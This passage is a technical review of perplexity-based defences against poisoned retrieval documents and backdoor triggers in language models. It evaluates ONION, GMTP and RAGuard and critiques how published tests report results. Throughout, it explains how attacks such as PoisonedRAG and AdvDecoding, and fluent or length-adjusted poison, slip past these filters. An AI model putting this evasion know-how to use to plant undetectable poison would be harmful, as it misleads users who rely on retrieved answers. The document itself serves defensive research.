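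The best window is about as long as the odd text. A longer window includes ordinary tokens that dilute the score, while a shorter one averages too few tokens to smooth out normal variation. Suppose ordinary NLLs have a standard deviation of 3 and vary independently. The 20 odd tokens then raise the average of a 20-token window by 7.5 times the standard deviation of that average. With a window of 5 or 80 tokens, the multiple is only 3.7. A developer doesn't know the length of the poison in advance, and any window length will detect some attacks better than others.

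Taking the highest of many scores also creates false positives. If a clean 20-token block has a 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold, about 1% of clean 200-token documents and 9.5% of clean 2,000-token documents will contain a block that crosses it. The developer therefore needs to set the threshold using the highest block score from each clean document, with clean documents similar in length to the ones being checked.

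Jain and colleagues tested perplexity filters on adversarial prompts, scoring either the whole prompt or ten-token windows. On strings optimised partly for low perplexity, the whole-prompt filter missed almost everything, while the windowed filter missed only about 20%. But the windowed filter also flagged more ordinary prompts, 8.9% on average compared with 6.3%. With Guanaco, one of the five scoring models, the share rose from 5.7% to 16.2%.

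Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested perplexity as a way to detect hidden instructions in emails that an AI assistant would retrieve. A 20-token window gave the best results, detecting 81% of the malicious emails with no false positives and 90.5% with a false positive rate of 0.5%. These attacks used unreadable strings of tokens, and perplexity did poorly on attacks written in readable language. According to the paper, code, web addresses and mathematics could also cause many false positives.

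*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) had less success. It scored 21 examples in ten-token windows before and after an attack called BEAST. The attack raised the average perplexity in nine examples but the highest window perplexity in only two. Added text raises the highest score only if it has higher perplexity than every window already in the document. Both measures also varied so much between examples that any single threshold would have led to many errors.

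### Deleting one word at a time

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, developed a score for single words. They wanted to remove backdoor triggers from text before a model reads it, on the assumption that the model might already contain a backdoor. ONION measures a sentence's perplexity with GPT-2, deletes one word, and measures again. The word's suspicion score is the fall in perplexity:

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

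Here p₀ is the perplexity of the full sentence and p_i is its perplexity without word i. ONION scores every word this way and removes those above a threshold. Deleting an out-of-place word lowers the perplexity because the word's own high NLL disappears and the words after it become easier to predict.

In tests on film reviews, the trigger "mn" scored 148.78 in a sentence containing "a society mn in transition", and the trigger "tq" scored 211.49 in another. Some ordinary words also scored high, such as "soccer", which scored 86.90 in a clean review. The trigger "mb" scored 86.88, so any threshold low enough to remove it would also remove "soccer".

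ONION found 75.7% of the trigger words in one of these tests, and 56.2% of the words it removed from poisoned sentences were triggers. When it removed the trigger, the backdoor worked only 18% of the time instead of 100%. But it removed at least one word from 29% of clean sentences. This did little harm to the model's accuracy, because a review usually makes sense without one word. Such errors would be a bigger problem for a filter that discards the whole text. A filter that flagged every sentence in which ONION found an outlier would have had an FPR of 29% and a miss rate of 22%, based on Qi and colleagues' counts. A higher threshold would reduce false positives but miss more triggers.

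Long documents are a problem for ONION too, since its score is the difference between two whole-text perplexities. Suppose one word has an NLL of 10 and every other word has an NLL of 3. Deleting the odd word lowers the perplexity from 40 to 20 in a ten-word text, but by only 0.14 in a 1,000-word text. A developer could instead use the fall in total NLL, which is 10 in both cases. ONION also needs one extra scoring run per word, so a 200-word passage takes 201 runs.

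A trigger of several words is harder to find because deleting any one of them leaves the others in place. For one model that Qi and colleagues tested on film reviews, ONION reduced the attack success rate by 60 percentage points when the triggers were rare words, but by only 24 when the trigger was an inserted sentence. *RAP* (2021), a paper on a rival defence, explains that inserting a natural sentence hardly changes the perplexity. ONION does even worse against triggers that don't depend on strange words. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), which studies emotional tone as a trigger, several attacks still succeeded 98% to 100% of the time after ONION cleaned the text.

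### Checking the words that matter to the retriever

Scoring every word creates many chances for a false positive. GMTP (gradient-based masked token probability), proposed in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, instead checks only the words that matter most to the retriever. An attacker who optimises tokens to match a question needs those tokens to strongly affect the match, so they should be among the words GMTP checks.

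1. Take a question and a retrieved document, and calculate how much a small change in each token's embedding would change the similarity between them. This is the size of the gradient.
2. Keep the tokens with above-average gradients, up to a maximum of ten.
3. Hide each of these tokens in turn, and use BERT to calculate the probability of the original token from the words on both sides.
4. Average the five lowest probabilities.
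5. Remove the document if this average is less than one-tenth of the average for a sample of relevant documents. The sample comes from 1,000 training questions.

As with perplexity, a token that is hard to predict is suspicious. The table compares the shares of retrieved poisoned documents removed by GMTP and by a GPT-2 filter that scores whole documents with a threshold of 200. The ranges cover three collections and two retrievers.

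| Attack | Whole-document perplexity | GMTP |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, with optimised tokens | 99.6–100% | 98.7–100% |
| Phantom, which causes refusals when a trigger is in the question | 100% | 100% |
| AdvDecoding, which also optimises for natural language | 2.1–86.7% | 96.7–100% |

GMTP had a false positive rate between 2.3% and 5.1%. It was no better than the simpler filter against the first two attacks, whose gibberish was already obvious, but much better against the third. It also took about 20% less time.

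GMTP removed useful documents despite its low FPR. The effect shows in nDCG@10, a standard measure of search quality that is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. On MS-MARCO with the Contriever retriever and no attack, GMTP lowered nDCG@10 from 0.515 to 0.386, while whole-document perplexity lowered it to 0.505. The false positives may have been mostly relevant documents. If someone asks about a person with a rare name, that name will have a large gradient in the right document, and BERT may give it a low probability, so GMTP could remove the document.

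GMTP was also less effective against poison with fewer optimised tokens. It removed at least 96% of PoisonedRAG documents with five such tokens, but only 50% to 70% of those with one. Averaging five probabilities still dilutes a single low one, though less than averaging over a whole document. If one token has a probability of 0.0001 and the other four have 0.2, the average is 0.16, far above the threshold of about 0.02 that GMTP used for Natural Questions with the other retriever, DPR. GMTP also needs the question and access to the retriever's gradients, so a developer cannot compute the score once at ingestion, as they can with ordinary perplexity.

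### Splitting a passage in two

RAGuard, from *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, splits each retrieved passage into two halves, either by length or at a punctuation mark. If f is the mean NLL of a half, R₁ is the first half and R₂ is the second, it computes two scores:

$$\text{PD}=f(R_1)-f(R_2),\qquad \text{PM}=\max\big(f(R_1),f(R_2)\big)$$

The test for PD flags the top and bottom 2.5% of scores, and the test for PM flags 2.5% at one end. Both set their cutoffs using a sample of 1,000 passages from the knowledge base. RAGuard's third test flags a passage whose similarity to the question is in the top 2.5%. RAGuard removes a passage if any of the three tests flags it. On clean text like the sample, the tests should flag at most about 10% of passages in total, and *Ranking Is Not Deciding* measured 9.8% in a re-implementation.

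The difference between the halves has an advantage over ordinary perplexity because each half is a baseline for the other. A passage in an unfamiliar dialect may have a high NLL in both halves, but the difference will be small. The maximum catches poison that is strange throughout, which the difference alone would miss. Both scores can fail if the odd text falls across the middle. In the 200-token example, with ten odd tokens in each half, PD is zero and PM is 3.5, the same as the mean for the whole document. The difference can also flag harmless passages, such as a paragraph followed by a table.

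The tests used 100 target questions per collection, with five poisoned texts for each question. RAGuard retrieved 15 passages instead of the usual five. The attacker knew the retriever's parameters, which the paper treats as the hardest case because the attacker can make the poison more likely to be retrieved. But it may be an easier case for a perplexity test, since the poison contains optimised tokens.

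The table gives the results for PoisonedRAG. Each cell shows the miss rate followed by the FPR.

| Filter | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-text perplexity | 40.7% / 69.7% | 41.6% / 39.6% | 58.7% / 70.4% |
| Windowed perplexity | 29.2% / 20.4% | 28.5% / 19.7% | 27.4% / 19.3% |
| RAGuard's two perplexity tests only | 10.7% / 4.3% | 35.0% / 2.5% | 29.5% / 4.6% |
| Full RAGuard, with question similarity | 3.8% / 2.8% | 7.6% / 3.9% | 5.9% / 9.9% |

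The 3.8% miss rate therefore doesn't come from perplexity alone. The third row, which the paper calls Variant I, is a fairer measure of scoring in halves. On all three collections, Variant I had fewer misses and far fewer false positives than whole-text perplexity. On Natural Questions, the whole-text filter was more likely to flag a clean passage than a poisoned one.

The comparison with windows is less clear. On MS-MARCO and HotpotQA, scoring the two halves missed slightly more poison than scoring windows, but produced at most about a quarter as many false positives. That made a flag much stronger evidence of poison. On MS-MARCO, the filter using halves flagged poisoned passages 26 times as often as clean ones, compared with 3.6 times for the windowed filter. But a higher threshold would also have reduced the windowed filter's false positives, and the paper doesn't show how much poison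 it would then have missed. The paper also doesn't give the window length or the thresholds for either of the simpler filters.

RAGuard also did well against the other three attacks in the paper. Across all four attacks and five collections, it missed between 0.1% and 8.5% of the poison. Windowed perplexity missed 16% to 29%, and whole-text perplexity missed 24% to 59%. (Two of the collections were versions of Natural Questions and MS-MARCO that included texts rewritten by a language model.)

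The paper's main measure, "detection accuracy", is supposed to be the share of all texts, poisoned and clean, that a filter classifies correctly. In almost every row, however, it equals one minus the miss rate, which is recall. For example, the whole-text filter on Natural Questions classified 59.3% of poisoned texts and 30.3% of clean ones correctly. Its accuracy over both kinds must lie between those two, but the paper gives it as 59.3%. RAGuard's 96.2% accuracy on the same collection also does not count its false positives.

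Some of the results also contradict one another. Adding a test can't reduce the number of passages RAGuard flags, so the full method can't have a lower FPR than the two perplexity tests alone. Yet on Natural Questions, the reported FPR is 2.8% for the full method and 4.3% for the perplexity tests. On MS-MARCO, the perplexity tests caught 65.0% of the poison and the similarity test caught 20.2%, so together they could catch at most 85.2%. That would leave a miss rate of at least 14.8%, about twice the 7.6% in the paper. The figures may come from different samples or thresholds, or some may be errors.

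With whole-text scores, the FPR on Natural Questions was 19.7% with no attack and 69.7% under PoisonedRAG. Adding poison to a knowledge base doesn't change the perplexity of the clean passages, so the threshold or the set of clean passages must have changed. The results also differ greatly from those in the GMTP paper, where a whole-text filter caught at least 99.6% of PoisonedRAG documents. Both papers tested the version with optimised tokens, but the proportion of these tokens in the poisoned documents may have differed.

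These problems make the exact size of RAGuard's advantage uncertain, but scoring short passages in halves probably helps somewhat. The benefit should shrink in longer documents, as in the 2,000-token example. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* found that enough clean prose around the poison defeated both RAGuard's perplexity tests and a whole-text filter.

### Does a larger scoring model help?

The RAGuard paper also compared three scoring models: GPT-2, one it calls Facebook-1.3B (1.3 billion parameters, probably Meta's OPT-1.3B), and Bloomz-560M (560 million parameters). Against PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, the miss rate was 3.8% with GPT-2, 4.9% with Bloomz-560M and 6.6% with Facebook-1.3B. The paper attributes GPT-2's success to having more parameters.

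This explanation doesn't fit the results. GPT-2 comes in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and the RAGuard paper doesn't state which one it used. Researchers who write only "GPT-2" often mean the smallest. The GMTP paper and *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) both used that version, and the latter says it followed Qi and colleagues. If RAGuard also used the smallest, then the smallest model did best and the largest did worst, the reverse of what the paper claims. Even if it used the 1.5-billion-parameter version, size would not explain why Bloomz-560M did better than a model more than twice as large.

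Facebook-1.3B may not have been a worse scoring model than GPT-2. In every comparison, across four attacks and three collections, it missed more poison but also flagged fewer clean passages. Against prompt injection on Natural Questions, for example, its miss rate was 10.5% and its FPR 3.8%, compared with 7.9% and 5.7% for GPT-2. A threshold that flags fewer passages would have the same effect. To tell which model separates poisoned from clean text better, the developer would have to compare their miss rates at the same FPR, or their AUROCs.

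This comparison also seems to contain a copying mistake. For attacks that make a system refuse to answer, the error rates for MS-MARCO and Natural Questions are all identical, and GPT-2's false positive rate is 9.8% here but 3.4% in the main results. The comparison is poor evidence for choosing either a larger or a smaller scoring model.

### Poison with no odd part

Scoring windows, deleting words and comparing halves are all ways to find a part of the text that is harder to predict than it should be. A poisoned passage that is fluent throughout may not have such a part. In the extreme case, where the token-by-token NLLs of poisoned and clean passages have the same distribution, no score computed from them can do better than chance, whether it uses the mean, the maximum or the difference between halves.

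Scoring parts of a document may work worse than scoring the whole when the poisoned text was written by a language model. Clean documents contain unusual names, quotations and figures, so a score based only on the 20 least predictable tokens would rank many of them as more suspicious than the poison.

Scoring each word separately avoids dilution, but it still doesn't reliably find false statements, such as the one naming Tim Cook as the chief executive of OpenAI. Honest text contains many equally improbable words, because it often gives names, dates and amounts that the reader doesn't already know. ONION gave a high score to "Jagger" in a film review for the same reason.

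The GMTP paper acknowledges that its method may fail to detect false information written without optimised tokens, and did not test it on such text. The RAGuard paper did test rewritten poison. On Natural Questions, RAGuard missed only 4.8% of the passages paraphrased by GPT-4 and 1.7% of those rewritten by people. These are strong results for fluent text, but they are for the full method, including the similarity test, and the paper doesn't report how many passages the perplexity tests would have caught alone. If the rewritten passages were as predictable as ordinary prose, the similarity test must have caught most of them, yet when used alone it missed 30.5% of the original poison on the same collection.

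## Can published detection rates be trusted?

A detection rate means little by itself because it depends on how the researchers made their poisoned text and where they set the perplexity threshold. Many papers leave out at least one of these details.

The most direct check so far is *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, a 2026 preprint that ran ten defences on the same retrieved documents. Each defence had to either keep or remove each document. Seven are re-implementations of published methods, including RAGuard and a GPT-2 perplexity filter. The other three are the paper's own classifier at three different thresholds. The documents came from four collections: Natural Questions, medical abstracts, financial reports and legal contracts.

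### Clues left by the test itself

Researchers rarely have poisoned documents from real attacks, so they make their own, usually with a program that builds hundreds the same way. If the program leaves a mark on every poisoned document, a filter can do well just by detecting that mark. PoisonedRAG's released code leaves an obvious one by starting every poisoned text with the exact target question. Clean documents seldom contain a user's exact question. In another team's run of the attack, all 500 poisoned texts contained the target question and none of 9,500 clean texts did.

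*Ranking Is Not Deciding* proposes two measures of such clues, neither of which requires running a filter. Containment is the share of poisoned documents that include the target question word for word, ignoring capitals, punctuation and extra spaces. Length overlap is the share of poisoned documents whose word count falls between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the clean documents. If poisoned and clean documents had the same length distribution, the overlap would be about 90%.

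The paper also includes two detectors that nobody would deploy, to show how useful each clue is. One checks little more than whether a document contains the question, and the other flags short documents. Each of the last three columns in the table gives the miss rate followed by the false positive rate (FPR).

| Collection | Containment | Length overlap | Question check | Length check | GPT-2 perplexity |
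|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 100% | 100% | 0% / 2.5% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0.5% |
| Financial | 100% | 91% | 0.9% / 29.8% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0.5% |
| Medical | 100% | 0% | 0% / 0.5% | 0% / 0% | 6.2% / 0% |
| Legal | 100% | 0% | 7.7% / 2.9% | 99.2% / 0% | 55.1% / 0% |

On the medical collection, counting words was enough to separate poisoned from clean documents perfectly. A sophisticated defence might use better signals than word counts, but a perfect score on this collection would not be evidence that it does.

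The two measures can miss a clue that a text is poisoned. All the poisoned texts for Natural Questions fall within the normal range of lengths, but that range is very wide and they are all near the short end, so length alone still has an AUROC of 0.806. The legal contracts have the reverse problem, because the paper cut them into pieces of exactly 150 words. Almost any other document therefore has an abnormal length, whoever wrote it.

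A perplexity filter's results depend more on how the poisoned text was written, because the filter doesn't check for the question or count words. For Natural Questions, the paper used the original PoisonedRAG texts, in which GPT-4 wrote the false claims. The GPT-2 filter missed all of them, with an AUROC of 0.773. For the medical collection, the paper made new texts by filling in templates based on the same attack. The filter missed only 6.2% of these, with an AUROC of 0.993. A study that used only the medical texts might have reported that perplexity detects PoisonedRAG. Length may also have contributed, since a scoring model has less context for predicting a short text, but four collections are too few to separate the causes.

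### How common the problem is

The paper also surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences against poisoned RAG documents and sorted them by the kind of poison they used.

| Poisoned text in the evaluation | Number of evaluations |
|---|---|
| Verifiably contains the target question | 8 |
| Has a length or repetition clue instead | 5 |
| Has neither the question nor such a clue | 2 |
| Impossible to determine from what was published | 6 |

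In one evaluation in the second group, every clean document had 100 words and most poisoned ones had 119 to 162, so word count alone distinguished poisoned from clean documents with an AUROC of 0.999. The original RAGuard evaluation is in the last group because its code was not released.

Code matters because a paper's description may not match what its authors ran. The TrustRAG defence paper describes removing the question as the default, but the released code has no option to do so. The PoisonedRAG release can also mislead, because its archive stores the texts without the question and the code adds it later. Two teams using the same release could therefore test different poison, with containment of 0% for one and 100% for the other.

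According to the survey, 12 of the 21 evaluations report no false positive rate (FPR) at the threshold they deploy. The survey's table clearly marks only ten as reporting none, so the other two must come from three borderline cases: one evaluation gives a partial error rate, one gives only the intended FPR, and one tests a method that is not a detector. Even if the count is ten, nearly half the evaluations don't show how many clean documents a user would lose. Only one of the 21 reports a ranking measure such as AUROC.

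### Removing the question

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* deleted the question from the original PoisonedRAG texts, changing nothing else, to test how much it mattered. The retriever still selected 93% of the texts for their target questions, down from 99%, so most could still have influenced an answer.

| Defence | Miss rate with question | Miss rate without | AUROC with question | AUROC without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
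| Question check | 0% | 88.2% | 1.000 | 0.718 |
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 0.953 | 0.758 |
| GPT-2 perplexity | 100% | 100% | 0.773 | 0.729 |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | none | none |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 7.0% | none | none |

RAGuard's miss rate quadrupled while its false positive rate stayed near 6%. Its similarity test is probably the reason, because a passage that begins with the user's question is bound to resemble that question. Whole-text perplexity hardly changed, which also suggests that most of RAGuard's success on these texts had little to do with negative log-likelihood.

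TrustRAG and RAGDefender did better because they compare the retrieved documents with one another. PoisonedRAG adds five similar texts for each question, and these remain similar after the question is deleted from them. An attack that adds only one document would not give these defenses a group of similar texts to detect.

A high removal rate also doesn't guarantee a useful result. The paper's experiment ran TrustRAG's released code on the top five documents for each of 100 questions, with the target question still in the poisoned texts. The code removed 99% of the poisoned documents it received. But all five documents were poisoned for 86 questions, and TrustRAG left the language model with no documents for 84 questions.

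A second experiment adjusted the poisoned documents to a normal length. Which change weakened the paper's own classifier more depended on the type of document. On financial documents, removing the question raised the miss rate by 42.1 percentage points, and correcting the length raised it by 1.4. On medical documents, removing the question raised it by 0.9 points, and correcting the length raised it by 98.3. Testing only one change could therefore make a defence look robust when the other would defeat it.

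The length experiment is also hard to interpret for perplexity, because any added words count towards a document's mean NLL. The GPT-2 filter missed 36.1% of the medical poison when it was lengthened with one kind of text, but none when it was lengthened by the same amount with another kind, so the misses were not an effect of length. A headline claim in an earlier draft of the paper was withdrawn for this reason.

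### Ranking and deciding

The GPT-2 filter missed every one of the original PoisonedRAG texts, even though its AUROC on them was 0.773. To see how this can happen, suppose ten clean documents have perplexities of 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 22, 40, 60 and 90, and the developer sets the threshold at 100. The table shows four possible sets of poisoned documents.

| Perplexities of the poisoned documents | AUROC | Missed at a threshold of 100 | FPR needed to catch half |
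|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 300, 400, 500 | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 92, 94, 96, 98 | 1.0 | 100% | 0% |
| 24, 26, 28, 30 | 0.7 | 100% | 30% |
| 13, 17, 21, 50 | 0.5 | 100% | 40% |

The threshold misses every poisoned document in the last three rows, but for different reasons. In the second row, the ranking is perfect, so the developer only needs to lower the threshold to 91. In the third, each poisoned document scores higher than seven of the ten clean ones, which gives a fair AUROC. But the three highest-scoring documents are all clean, so any threshold that catches poison also flags those three. In the fourth, the ranking is no better than chance.

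The original PoisonedRAG texts resemble the case in the third row. When *Ranking Is Not Deciding* lowered the GPT-2 threshold until the filter flagged 5% of clean documents, it still missed 80.9% of the poisoned ones.

The paper's own classifier failed in a way closer to the second row. After one of the length changes on the medical collection, its AUROC was still 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of the poison at its deployed threshold. The share of all added poison that reached the language model rose from 0% to 94%. At a threshold with a 5% FPR, the classifier would have missed 32.1%. The paper calls this calibration collapse, because the ranking remains useful but the threshold no longer suits the scores. It calls the failure in the fourth row signal collapse. After both changes on the medical collection, the classifier's AUROC fell to 0.503, so changing the threshold could not have fixed it.

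Readers need both the AUROC of 0.953 and the miss rate of 98.6% to tell whether a new threshold would help. They would think the classifier still worked if they saw only the AUROC, or that it had learned nothing useful if they saw only the miss rate.

Easy test sets can also make a badly chosen threshold look good. The paper compared three rules for setting its classifier's threshold, including one based on the harm from each kind of error. In 12 of 26 test conditions, all three rules made the same decision on every document. On the unmodified medical poison, no document scored between the basic threshold and the harm-based one. A test like this can't show which rule is better, because poisoned and clean documents score so far apart that almost any threshold separates them.

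### How far to trust the retest

The retest also has weaknesses, many of which the paper acknowledges. It covers only four collections, all far smaller than the largest real knowledge bases, and each result comes from 40 questions. If the poisoned texts for a question tend to be caught or missed together, a miss rate near 50% could be off by about 15 percentage points in either direction by chance. Chance can't explain a rise as large as RAGuard's, from 19.1% to 76.3%, but it may explain smaller differences between defences.

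Only the original PoisonedRAG texts come from an attack's own authors. For the other 15 combinations of attack and collection, the paper made the poisoned texts from templates, and it treats its detection results on them as upper limits.

The two measures of a test set also predict individual results poorly. Across 90 combinations of collection, attack and defence, they predicted the wrong direction 40 times, which is hardly better than guessing. The paper claims only that they predict which collections will produce near-perfect scores, and bases this on just four collections.

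Re-implementing a defence can introduce errors. In an earlier draft, the paper's version of a defence called DRS flagged 94.5% of clean medical documents because it was calibrated on too few examples. The corrected version flags 3.5%. The paper's versions of TrustRAG and RAGDefender gave similar results to the released code when the two were compared. Its version of RAGuard was not compared in this way, so the original's miss rate may differ from the 76.3% measured for the re-implementation.

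The paper also gives RAGuard a miss rate of 76.3% in the main results but 16.2% in an appendix, on what it describes as the same texts without the question. It doesn't explain the difference, but a labelling mistake in the appendix seems more likely than a real contradiction, because the appendix figures for other defences and for the share of poison retrieved are close to the main results for texts *with* the question.

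### A tokeniser in place of a scoring model

Some papers don't make clear what their perplexity scores measure. Zou et al. and Wu et al. name only cl100k_base as the source of their scores, but cl100k_base is a tokeniser and assigns no probabilities.

Both teams must have obtained probabilities from somewhere else. They may have used a language model that the papers don't name, or calculated probabilities from how often each token occurs. The papers' descriptions don't make clear which method either team used. The choice matters because token frequencies don't reflect word order. With frequencies alone, "The water is very clear" and "clear very is water The" would get the same score if they contained the same tokens. Such a score could identify rare words but not ungrammatical text.

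Zou and colleagues' main conclusion doesn't depend on the answer, because the GPT-2 filter in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* also failed on their texts. Wu and colleagues' AUROC of 0.23 has weaker support. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* found a similar reversal with a named model, but it tested a different attack and collection. Until someone repeats the fact-checking test with a known scoring model, 0.23 is better treated as a sign that the poison was fluent than as a measurement of a particular filter's performance.

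### What a credible test must report

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* ends with six reporting rules for filters that screen retrieved documents. Those rules and the problems above suggest that a test of a perplexity filter should report at least the following.

1. The scoring model and its version, how the software handles long documents, and whether the score is a mean over the whole text or over part of it.
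2. Who or what wrote the poisoned text, how often it contains the target question, and how its lengths compare with those of the clean documents. These figures should describe the text as it entered the knowledge base, and the researchers should release that text if they can do so safely.
3. The rule for setting the threshold, the number of clean documents used to calibrate it, and both the miss rate and the FPR it gives on new documents.
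4. The AUROC, and the miss rate at an FPR that other studies also use, such as 1% or 5%. Comparing each filter at its own threshold can reward the one that flags the most text. The paper describes a zero miss rate with an FPR above one half as "a closed door, not a detector".
5. The results of trivial detectors, such as a word count, on the same documents.
6. At least two experiments that each remove a different clue, including any that made no difference. For each, the researchers should check that the retriever still selects the altered poison and that it still makes its false claim.

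Researchers should also report how many documents and questions each percentage is based on. If a filter flags none of 200 clean documents, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, it would flag around 40,000 clean texts in the full Natural Questions collection.

Researchers also need to keep the test documents separate from anything used to build the filter. An earlier version of *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, which a conference rejected, reported perfect detection for a competing method. The researchers later found that they had trained that method on the test documents and their correct labels, and they withdrew the result.

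## How much clean data does it remove, and does the model suffer?

Nearly everything that a perplexity filter removes from a large collection will be clean, because poisoned text is so rare. In the earlier example of 500 poisoned passages among the 2,681,468 clean ones in Natural Questions, a filter with 90% recall would give these results:

| FPR | Clean passages flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
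|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26,815 | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 2,681 | 14% |
| 0.01% | 268 | 63% |

For half of the flags to be correct, the filter could flag only about one clean passage in 6,000. A stricter threshold catches less poison unless the poison's scores are extreme, like those of random tokens.

At query time, the filter checks only a few passages, but it does so for every question. Suppose the retriever returns 15 clean passages, and the chance that the filter flags one doesn't depend on whether it flags the others.

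| FPR | Average number of passages removed | Queries that lose at least one passage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.05 | 4% |
| 2.5% | 0.4 | 32% |
| 10% | 1.5 | 79% |
| 19.7% | 3.0 | 96% |

In practice, flagged passages probably cluster by subject, because passages on the same subject share vocabulary and style. Fewer queries would then lose any passages, but those that did would lose more.

Most queries are not under attack, so any passage the filter flags for them is a false positive. At a 2.5% false positive rate, a system that answers 10,000 questions a day would lose about 3,750 clean passages a day.

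The number of clean passages a filter removes depends mainly on its threshold. The GPT-2 filter in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* removed only 0.3% of clean documents at a strict threshold, but at that threshold it also missed all the original PoisonedRAG texts. RAGDefender removed 5.7% of clean documents, the first stage of TrustRAG removed 24.4%, and a defence that looks for contradictions between documents removed 42.0%.

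### Which clean text does it flag?

Very short texts are at high risk. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the GPT-2 perplexity of three short sentences:

| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 137 |
| This film is bad | 237 |
| This film is goodd | 1,045 |

The GMTP paper's GPT-2 threshold of 200 would flag the second sentence, even though nothing is wrong with it. The first few tokens of any text are hard to predict because the model has little context, and a four-word text has no later tokens to bring the average down. A single typing error then multiplies the score by more than seven. Product reviews, support tickets and chat messages are often this short.

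Alon and Kamfonas found the same problem in 2023, when they used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven sources. Prompts in correct English generally scored low. The high scores came from single words and short phrases, particularly ones with non-English text, mathematics, code, misspellings or unusual symbols. Some scored ten times higher than the adversarial prompts the filter was meant to catch.

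Their classifier that used both perplexity and prompt length avoided most of these false positives, because the attack they studied adds a long string to a prompt, while the harmless prompts with very high perplexity were mostly short. Length would help less with documents, because poisoned documents can be as short as clean ones. The classifier also missed all 23 human-written attacks in its test set.

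Technical writing tends to have high perplexity even when it is long and carefully edited. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) gives typical GPT-2 perplexities of 20 to 40 for web text and 50 to 80 for technical documentation, though he mentions these figures only in passing and doesn't show how he measured them. One of his test collections contains 156,777 documents from a network security company's documentation, with many product terms, code blocks and configuration settings. A scoring model trained on general web pages would predict much of this text poorly.

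A perplexity filter might flag many clean legal documents or few, because case citations, party names and defined terms are hard to predict, but contracts also repeat standard clauses almost word for word. The GPT-2 filter in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* flagged none of the clean legal documents after calibration on documents from the same collection.

Names that are rare in the scoring model's training data have especially high perplexity, so a filter that uses a model trained mainly on English web pages may be more likely to flag a staff directory from Lagos than one from London.

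The choice of scoring model matters a lot for languages other than English. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) replaced GPT-Neo with GPT-2 in a perplexity-based detector of machine-written text. The false positive rate rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the detector became noticeably worse on multilingual text. The paper attributes this to GPT-2's mostly English training data, which makes its probabilities for other languages less stable. A poison filter uses those probabilities differently, so the size of the effect may differ, but the cause would be the same.

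Filters of this kind can also favour some groups of writers. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) scored articles from US high school newspapers with the sort of quality filter that OpenAI used to select web pages for GPT-3. The filter tended to give higher scores to articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores also did not match other measures of quality, such as factual accuracy.

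That filter was a classifier trained to recognise text resembling chosen reference sources, not a perplexity threshold. But a perplexity filter also favours text that resembles a reference, the scoring model's training data, so it could have a similar bias. To measure that bias, a developer would need false positive rates for each dialect or group of authors. The RAG tests described so far give these rates only for each collection.

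A perplexity filter may also flag machine-written text less often than human writing. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, the RAGuard paper, extended two collections by adding 5,000 texts that a language model had rewritten. With no attack, whole-text filtering flagged 19.7% of clean passages from the original Natural Questions and 16.4% from the extended version. For MS-MARCO, the figures were 20.5% and 13.7%. The most likely explanation is that the retriever selected some of the rewritten texts and that these were easier to predict, although the paper doesn't test this.

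The overall FPR can be low even when the rate for one group is much higher. Suppose a knowledge base has 9,500 clean documents in English and 500 in Finnish, and a filter removes 95 of the English ones and 400 of the Finnish ones. The overall FPR is about 5%, but the rate is 1% for English and 80% for Finnish. A developer who calibrated the threshold on a random sample of the whole collection would see the expected 5% and might not notice that most of the Finnish documents were gone.

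A separate threshold for each language or document type would spread the errors more evenly. But the threshold for Finnish would have to be much higher, so the filter would miss more poisoned Finnish text. A scoring model that predicts Finnish text well would avoid this trade-off, which is a reason to use a separate model for each language, as Wenzek and colleagues did.

### Thresholds on a new collection

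A perplexity threshold marks a position in one collection's distribution of scores. In another collection, the same number may mark a very different position.

Suppose perplexities are log-normally distributed, with a median of 30 for web text and 65 for technical documentation (the midpoints of Thornton's ranges), and a standard deviation of 0.4 on the log scale for both. A threshold set at the 95th percentile for web text, which is 58, would flag 61% of clean technical documents instead of 5%. The reverse mistake is harder to notice because it produces almost no false alarms. A threshold set at the 95th percentile for technical documentation, which is 126, would flag only about one clean web page in 6,000, but it would also miss any poison with a perplexity of 100.

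The prompt filters that Jain and colleagues tested in 2023 flagged none of the requests used for calibration, but up to 11.1% of ordinary instructions from another set, AlpacaEval. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* also warns that a single threshold may not suit prompts on different topics.

Published perplexity averages are a poor substitute for measuring the collection being filtered. In their RAGPart paper, Pathmanathan and colleagues report an average GPT-2 perplexity of 143 for unpoisoned documents, several times the upper end of Thornton's range for web text. They give the same figure for Natural Questions and FiQA, which is surprising because one contains encyclopaedia passages and the other financial discussions. *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, which used Llama-2-7B, reports averages of 29.0 and 20.1 for clean passages from these two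 collections. A few extreme documents, different handling of long texts or a different scoring model could each account for gaps of this size.

Other detectors also have trouble with new collections. Thornton tested four on a collection of Wikipedia articles and on questions and answers from a computer security forum. One, which looks for unusual keywords, had an F1 score (which weights precision and recall equally) of 0.400 on Wikipedia but 0.010 on the forum, where words such as "bypass" and "injection" are part of ordinary discussion. He describes these tests as exploratory and did not include perplexity, but they support his advice not to assume that a defence tested on general knowledge will work on technical documents.

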